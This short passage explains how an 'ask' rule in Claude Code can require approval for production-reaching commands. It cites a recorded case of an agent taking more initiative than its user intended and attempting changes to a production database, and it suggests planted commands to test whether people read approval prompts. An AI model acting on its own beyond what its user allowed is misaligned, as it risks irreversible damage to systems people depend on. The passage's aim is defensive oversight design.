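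Switching modes relies on the user recognising a high-stakes task in advance. Anthropic has recorded a case in which an agent took more initiative than the user intended and attempted changes to a production database. A user in that position has no reason to switch modes beforehand. A company can reduce this risk with an "ask" rule, which makes Claude Code request approval for the actions it names in every mode. If the rule covers only commands that reach production, the developer gets a few important prompts instead of hundreds of mostly unimportant ones. A company could use planted commands to test whether people read those prompts more carefully.
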